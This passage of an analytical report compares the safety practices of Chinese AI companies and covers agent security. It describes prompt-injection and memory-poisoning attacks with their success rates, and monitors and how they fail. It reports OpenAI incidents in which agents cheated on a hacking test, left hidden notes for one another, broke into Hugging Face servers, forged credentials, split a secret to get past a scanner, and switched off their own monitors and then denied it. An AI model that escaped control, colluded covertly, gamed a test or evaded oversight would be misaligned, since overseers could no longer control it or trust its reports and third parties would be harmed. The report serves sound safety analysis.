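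Alibaba is the only one of the five Chinese giants with clear published safety work from both its model developers and its security staff. The Future of Life Institute credits it with a two-layered strategy that spans the Qwen team and the security team, but the two teams' papers overlap more than that description suggests.

### Do safety grades follow placement?

If safety work suffered from being in a security unit, companies that put it there might get worse safety grades. The Future of Life Institute has published two sets of grades recent enough to test this. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), released that December, covers eight companies and 35 indicators. The July 2026 edition added the French developer Mistral and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

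Outside experts grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, using public documents and a survey of the companies. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth zero. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | Both times |
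| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | July only |
| Zhipu | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | December only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not covered | 0.33 (F) | No |

(The July edition's text gives OpenAI a C+ although its table has a C, so the scores are more useful than the letters.)

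Where a company places its safety work explains little of the difference in scores. Anthropic, Zhipu and DeepSeek all appear to keep safety close to the people who train their models, yet their July scores range from 2.66 to 0.47. Google, Meta and Alibaba each have a security team alongside another team, and their scores range from 2.01 to 0.87.

Neither edition of the index grades Tencent, Baidu, Ant or 360, the companies that would matter most for this comparison. The index mainly chooses developers whose models rank near the top of a public leaderboard, and it also omits Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and ByteDance. Because no graded company houses safety mainly in its security units, the index can't show whether that arrangement does better or worse. Alibaba comes closest, but its arrangement is mixed, and its grade alone isn't enough to judge Tencent, Baidu, Ant and 360.

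Even a longer list would have a problem, because the grades closely track how much companies disclose. In both editions, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 56 with eight companies and 1 in 126 with nine. Between the two editions, Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh.

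Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, and the answers fill gaps that would otherwise count against a company. The grades don't prove that answering helps, however, because companies with more safety work have more to report, Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, and reviewers criticised xAI for sexual images made with its chatbot. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

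Alibaba's grades illustrate the difficulty. It got an F for risk assessment, which depends heavily on what a company publishes about its tests. For current harms, where reviewers can look at benchmark results, it got a C−, just below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received. The reviewers also praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Alibaba may therefore be closer to the leaders in how its models behave than in how much it discloses.

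The index probably undervalues security units in particular. Their staff are well qualified to protect model weights, but the index doesn't directly assess how much a company spends on this because companies rarely disclose it. Reviewers also slightly raised Alibaba's and Zhipu's grades for safety frameworks because both have dedicated safety teams, so a company's structure can affect its grade before anyone knows whether the structure works.

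Small changes in score between the editions are even less informative, because two reviewers left, one joined, and not every reviewer graded every area. Alibaba's fall of 0.11 points could easily reflect the new panel and indicators rather than anything the company did.

### Alignment research and the power to delay a release

The most important difference is whether anyone outside the security unit studies alignment and can delay a release. A company needs both the research and the power to delay. The payment bot would pass a red team's attacks, so it might take an alignment researcher to discover the false closures. If the launch is the next morning and nobody will postpone it, the company will release the bot with a fault it knows about.

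None of the Western companies clearly has both. OpenAI has an alignment team and a Safety Advisory Group, but its leaders can override the group. Anthropic has the most detailed framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, with an officer responsible for it and outside reviews of its risk reports. But it has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and the institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened theirs too. Microsoft promises to pause regardless of what competitors do, but it still has no threshold for loss of control that would trigger a pause.

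Tencent, Baidu, Ant and 360 may have alignment researchers who publish little, or executives who quietly postpone models, but neither is visible from outside. At Alibaba, cloud security experts and the privacy team hold the documented vetoes, and none of them are known to study alignment.

One of the index's reviewers argued that alignment is inadequate as a main strategy, because the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably come from models that comply too readily. A company that replaced its security staff with alignment researchers would probably also do worse at stopping fraud and hacking.

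Microsoft's experience also suggests that a security team can learn to consider risks that don't come from attackers. Microsoft's team did so by hiring people from other fields, and a Chinese security lab could do the same without moving to another department. The lab would still need someone with the authority to hold back a model based on what those people found.

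## Does security expertise prepare these companies for AI agents and AI cyber risk?

Security expertise prepares the five companies well for most of the work of protecting AI agents and for roughly half of the work of assessing AI cyber risk. Agents bring model safety closer to what security staff already know, because an agent can do harm through files, passwords and payments as well as words. Protecting an agent means stopping outsiders from hijacking it and keeping it within its permissions. Models that can find and exploit software flaws also fall within the staff's field. Assessing AI cyber risk means measuring how much a model could help someone attack computer systems and deciding what to do about it before release.

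| Job | Step | Does a security lab know how? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect an agent | List the files, tools and accounts it can reach | Yes |
| | Find ways for outsiders to give it instructions | Yes |
| | Limit its permissions and isolate it | Yes |
| | Attack it in a realistic test range | Yes |
| | Watch for harm that no outsider caused | Partly |
| Assess cyber risk | Choose the attacks that matter | Yes |
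| | Build a test range of vulnerable systems | Yes |
| | Draw out the model's full ability | Partly |
| | Measure how much it helps a novice | No |
| | Judge how severe the attacks would be | Yes |
| | Set a threshold and decide on release | No |

The right-hand column is an inference from the labs' published work.

A model can score badly on a hacking test because it refuses the task or because the tester gave it poor tools. Xuanwu's Atuin showed how much more a better system can get out of the same model, so a good security lab can already do part of the work of measuring a model's full ability. Security labs have less practice at retraining a model to remove its refusals or checking whether it is underperforming on purpose.

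Measuring how much a model helps novices requires an experiment with human participants. Suppose 40 amateurs try to break into a practice network, and half of them are allowed to use the model. If 4 of the 20 without it succeed and 11 of the 20 with it do, the model has raised the success rate from 20% to 55%. A lab's own hackers are unsuitable participants because they would succeed without the model.

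Security staff routinely rate the severity of flaws, but these ratings mainly help engineers decide what to fix first. A release threshold requires the company to decide in advance how much help to attackers is too much, and executives who want to launch have to abide by that decision.

### OpenClaw and Tencent's response

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run on a person's computer, where it executes commands, changes files, browses the web and keeps information from one session to the next. It spread quickly through China in early 2026. On 6 March, Tencent staff helped more than 500 people install it outside the company's headquarters, and about 80% of them had no technical background, according to Cheng's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition*.

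The authorities were less enthusiastic. In February, the industry ministry's vulnerability database listed a warning about some versions. Concordia AI reports that in mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of prompt injection, malicious plug-ins and agents that misread what the user wants, and that the Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". An agent can misread a user without any attacker being involved, so official concern went beyond hacking from the start.

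Tencent soon had similar agents. One of them, QClaw, came from the team behind PC Manager, Tencent's security and maintenance software, according to an AI-generated timeline from Caixin Global (2026). Ding Ning, who runs developer AI products at Tencent Cloud, told reporters that another, WorkBuddy, works only inside folders the user has chosen. WorkBuddy builds on a sandbox, an isolated environment that Tencent had developed years earlier for programmers. The folder limit is sound because it holds whether an attacker, a bad plan or a vague request causes the agent to go wrong, but it doesn't protect anything inside the chosen folders.

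Skills are harder to secure because they contain instructions and code written by strangers. Xie Yizhi, the head of Tencent's AI agent security centre, described an automated review that combines fixed rules, signatures of known malware and AI agents that look for malicious code. If the review finds a risk, it blocks the skill.

Tencent's own Zhuque Lab has published good evidence of how difficult such reviews are. The lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 attackers uploaded 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHub, a skill marketplace for OpenClaw, and that users installed them 247,000 times. When the lab scanned the marketplace in April, it had grown from fewer than 2,000 skills to over 50,000 in 90 days, and one account had published 955 skills in three months. The scan found 27,818 skills that asked for network access. The lab gives this as 74.6%,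 which implies a base of about 37,000 skills rather than 50,000. Most of these skills may be harmless, but one that can both read files and use the internet can send out stolen data hidden in its normal traffic.

Scanners often flag different skills as dangerous. OpenClaw's developers compared three methods on 67,453 skills. Of the suspect skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one method and 0.69% by all three. Zhuque then tested three rival tools on its own benchmark. Cisco's wrongly flagged 24% of harmless skills, while Nvidia's raised fewer false alarms but missed more malicious skills than the other two. In June the security firm Trail of Bits got malicious samples past several scanners with fairly simple tricks.

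The lab also found many skills that were not malicious but contained careless code, such as passwords written into a script, which an attacker could later exploit. Security labs are familiar with this kind of problem, and Zhuque gave it a separate category.

### Ant's five layers and ClawAegis

Staff at Ant Group and Tsinghua University responded with *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which divides an agent's work into five stages and proposes a layer of defence for each.

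| Stage | Example of a threat | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | A malicious skill replaces a legitimate one | Code checks and digital signatures |
| Input | A web page contains hidden orders | A small model that flags orders in material meant as data |
| Inference | A false rule enters the agent's memory | Checks before saving, with backups to restore |
| Decision | The plan drifts away from the request | A second model that compares the plan with the request |
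| Execution | A command exceeds the agent's permissions | Limits in the operating system, and human approval for risky steps |

The fourth layer is the most interesting one for model safety. In one of the paper's cases, a user asked for a basic security check, and the agent changed the firewall and restarted services without confirmation until nobody could reach the machine. Each step was easy to justify by itself. The paper calls this "intent drift" and notes that no attacker took part. Ant's security staff evidently do study some failures of this kind when they break a system.

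Deng and colleagues present the design as defence in depth, in which a second layer stops what the first one misses, but for ten of the 15 threats in their own coverage table, including prompt injection and memory poisoning, the table shows only one layer providing any protection. They give no measurements of how well the layers work. They also treat the model's weights as trustworthy, which puts tampering with the model out of scope. That assumption is reasonable for a study of outside attacks, but a company worried about deception couldn't make it.

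Ant's AI Security Lab and Tsinghua also released ClawAegis, an open-source program that implements part of this design. It sits between the agent and the operating system. When the agent calls a skill, ClawAegis checks the call against a list of rules and allows, changes or stops it. It also keeps a log and cuts off endless loops, according to AntTech's *How ClawAegis Secures OpenClaw AI Agents with a Native Immunity System*.

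Security engineers write the rules, which can match the name of a skill or a command. Like Alipay's older fraud rules, they are quick and easy to inspect, but they let through any harmful action that matches no rule. AntTech's article gives no figures for attacks stopped or harmless actions blocked. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenClaw defences in general. Most confine the agent or look for known patterns, which reduces the damage but does not guarantee that the agent does only what its user asked.

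### Agent3σ and what the attacks revealed

Ant has published much better evidence on attack than on defence. Ant and five universities launched Agent3σ, a platform that tests agents at three levels. The first level gives the model fixed examples, such as the text of a malicious web page. The second simulates the pages, emails and tools an agent would use, and the third runs the agent with real ones. AntTech's *Ant Group and Five Universities Unveil Agent3σ* reports that some models looked safe on fixed examples but did noticeably worse once they had tools. It names Claude Opus 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus as strong performers but gives no scores.

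*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026), an Ant-led paper whose code uses the name of Agent3σ's middle level, reports scores for agents under attack. The team ran 1,512 attacks on a real copy of OpenClaw with eleven different models, three times each. About half used standard prompt-injection tricks. The rest exploited the way agents work. Some split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, some hid it in a file the agent would trust, and some gave an instruction so vague that the most natural reading did damage. A separate model read the full record of each run, including every tool call, and judged whether the harm had occurred. Its verdict matched a human's in 193 of 200 sampled runs.

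| Model running OpenClaw | Standard attacks that succeeded | Agent-specific attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2% | 15.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5, largest version | 27.5% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.9% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5, smallest version | 45.3% | 77.7% |
| Average of all eleven | 22.9% | 47.4% |

(An attack counts here if it worked in at least one of three runs. On average, 21.8% of the agent-specific attacks worked in all three.)

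Attacks that unfolded over several turns succeeded more often (51.3%) than those in a single message (40.9%). Part of that gap may be because the single-message attacks included more old, well-known tricks. In one multi-turn attack, a document in the workspace contained bad advice about what to put in technical guides. All eleven agents saved the advice to memory and later followed it, putting login details into a guide for a new colleague. Ant's SingGuard-NSFA would probably struggle with a case like that because it examines one message at a time.

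Ma and colleagues also tested two existing guardrails on two of the agents. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 3.3% to 17.8% of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 2.7% to 5.2% of ordinary conversations. Its developers built it to judge text, so this was a hard test, but a company that just moved its chatbot filter to an agent would get very little protection.

The choice of model also matters a great deal. In a separate test, *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 83.0% of attacks in OpenClaw with no extra defence, compared with 68.1% for Qwen3 Max and 17.0% for DeepSeek V3.2. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that the same model can be safe in one agent and dangerous in another, depending on the surrounding software. A security lab can rebuild the software, but to improve the model it has to persuade the people who train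 it, and at Tencent and Ant those people are in a different team.

### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

OpenAI's incident reports from 2026 are the most detailed public record of agents that caused harm on their own. In the largest case, agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what the company's staff saw and when.

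During training in May, agents that should have worked alone began leaving notes for each other in an internal service that supplies software packages. Some found a way to reach the internet through it. One team at OpenAI noticed part of this in late May, but the people who later handled the incident didn't hear about it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes.

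This was competent security work, and it failed because nobody had dealt with the agents. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board. Over the following days they found login details on the public internet, exploited unknown flaws at Hugging Face and took control of servers there. On 13 July they forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's own package service. A security alert about unusual use of credentials exposed them on 19 July.

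The cause was the agents' training and their task. The agents were taking a difficult hacking test with 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems discussed on the message board. The agents were looking for answers to copy, and OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which no firewall rule would have corrected.

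OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident. It is still believable, since the agents wrote openly about attacking a third party, but a model that kept such thoughts out of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

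When a scanner blocked another OpenAI model from using a secret access code, the model split the code into pieces the scanner didn't recognise and joined them again later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that checking single actions is no longer enough and that a monitor has to follow the whole sequence. Ant's testers reached much the same conclusion from attacks.

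In October, two OpenAI coding agents weakened their own supervision. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the first agent, which staff had told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. The second removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then denied doing so. OpenAI couldn't say whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring, and the cause was still unknown when Zorz (2026) covered the case in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

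The table sorts these behaviours by whether ordinary security monitoring would notice them. The answers are partly inference.

| What the agent did | Would security monitoring notice? |
|---|---|
| Forged administrator credentials | Yes, but at OpenAI it took six days |
| Left notes for other agents in a shared service | Probably not, because they look like normal uploads |
| Switched off its monitor | Yes, if a separate system checks that the monitor is running |
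| Denied having done so | Only if somebody compares the answer with the logs |
| Cheated on a task within its permissions | No |

A lab like Zhuque or Ant's would handle the cases in the first and third rows well. It could learn to handle the fourth without much trouble, since people who investigate break-ins routinely check accounts of what happened against logs. The last row includes the payment bot's false closures, and the lab would have to define honest work before it could monitor cases like these.

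Ant already has most of what it needs for such a study. For ASEval, the team also ran all eleven models on 742 ordinary tasks that involved no attack, for a total of 8,162 runs. It scored those runs on whether the agent finished the task, and applied its general security score only to the attacks. If the team also applied that score to the ordinary runs, it would have a first measure of how often agents do damage when no one is attacking them.

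It's hard to know whether Chinese companies have had incidents like OpenAI's. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the American evaluation group METR, includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. This most likely reflects which companies publish their incidents rather than whose agents behave worst. Even OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). Zhou Hongyi's stories of agents probing 360's firewall suggest that similar incidents happen in China too.

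### Standards and official tests for agents

China's official bodies have begun to turn their warnings about agents into standards. In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report that covers an agent's perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with a countermeasure for each. According to AI Safety in China, the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also proposes limits on what an agent may do by itself and ways for people to step in, which would help against a misbehaving agent whatever the cause.

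The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. They cover security testing, connections between agents, groups of cooperating agents, and the classification of agent applications. Security labs could start on nearly all of this now. The work on groups of agents is timely given what happened at OpenAI, but a communication standard won't by itself reveal improper communication between agents.

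Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in early February, under the China AI Industry Alliance. Concordia AI mentions this in one line and does not give the terms or name the signatories, so the commitments are weak evidence of what any of the five companies does.

CAICT's tests are more informative. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, kept the original tests of content, resistance to attack and applications, and added agents, particular industries such as finance and energy, and frontier risks such as deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many couldn't reliably refuse a harmful task. This is roughly what one would expect from an industry that has spent three years filtering text for regulators. The tests that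 CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, so it may not test the frontier risks until later.

### How much could a model help an attacker?

CAICT has also produced the most useful Chinese figures on cyber risk. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk, according to ChinAI.

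CAICT published most of the results without the models' names. Eleven of the 15 models were rated medium or high risk, and only six of the 15 came from companies other than Alibaba, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have received one of those ratings.

Concordia AI's breakdown of the ratings shows that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40% of requests that testers disguised using advanced methods. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

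These numbers are worrying, but they cover only part of a cyber-risk assessment. They come closest to measuring how much the models help novices, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the same people would have found working code through a search engine. The overall ratings also combine misuse with malfunctions such as faulty code, so a model could presumably get a worse rating for writing faulty code. People could already download the models when CAICT tested them, so a high-risk rating can warn users and embarrass the developer but can't prevent access to the model.

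Other tests measure what models can do rather than what they refuse. Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners built PACEbench, which uses several connected machines and real defences instead of isolated puzzles. In late 2025, seven leading models could exploit some simple flaws but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past the defences. The researchers concluded that models weren't yet a significant threat. That conclusion was soon out of date, because OpenAI's agents were breaking into a real company's servers the following July. DeepSeek V4 Pro still fell short of that in Concordia's tests. Models clearly differ a lot, so a company can't rely on last year's test of another company's model.

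CAICT planned another round of coding-model tests for June and July 2026, with certificates for participating companies. These certificates are useful to firms that sell security, but they don't replace a threshold that the developer sets for itself.

The five companies' own documents, including Alibaba's rules for Qwen and Baidu's report on ERNIE 5.0, leave much of this question open. Tencent and 360 have at least measured ability with CyberGym, but they used their scores to show how well their tools find flaws. A high score could also be a reason for caution, depending on the threshold a company sets. 360 has in effect set one by restricting access to Tulongfeng. It would be more useful to know what score led to that decision, and whether the same score would stop the release of an ordinary coding model.

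### Reporting the flaws that AI finds

A Chinese company whose model finds a software flaw also has to follow the *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, which the industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in July 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry's database within two days. Anyone who finds a flaw in another company's product generally can't publish it before a fix is ready, and can't give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider.

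The companies have reason to take the ministry seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in much of the world's software, and told its foreign developers. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information because the company hadn't also promptly told the government.

The rules date from when people found flaws one by one. A system that finds thousands, like 360's Tulongfeng, could overwhelm both the database and the engineers who have to write the fixes. Every report that arrives before a fix also adds to the government's stock of usable flaws, and AI makes that stock grow faster. Officials could use these reports to warn the public, as they did with OpenClaw, or to hack targets. The text of the rules doesn't remove the worry about hacking.

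The exception for providers still lets Chinese labs help foreign companies fix flaws in their own products. Tencent's Zhuque Lab says it has helped Nvidia, Google and Microsoft fix serious ones. Sharing an unpublished flaw with a foreign evaluator or a rival AI developer would be riskier. This could hinder cyber-risk assessment, because the most convincing proof that a model is dangerous is a list of new flaws it has found, and a Chinese company couldn't show that list to outside experts abroad until the fixes were released.

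The rules also cover flaws in products, such as the ones OpenAI's agents exploited. An agent's tendency to look for such flaws isn't obviously a product flaw itself, so a security lab that found that tendency in its own company's model might have no duty to report it to the database.
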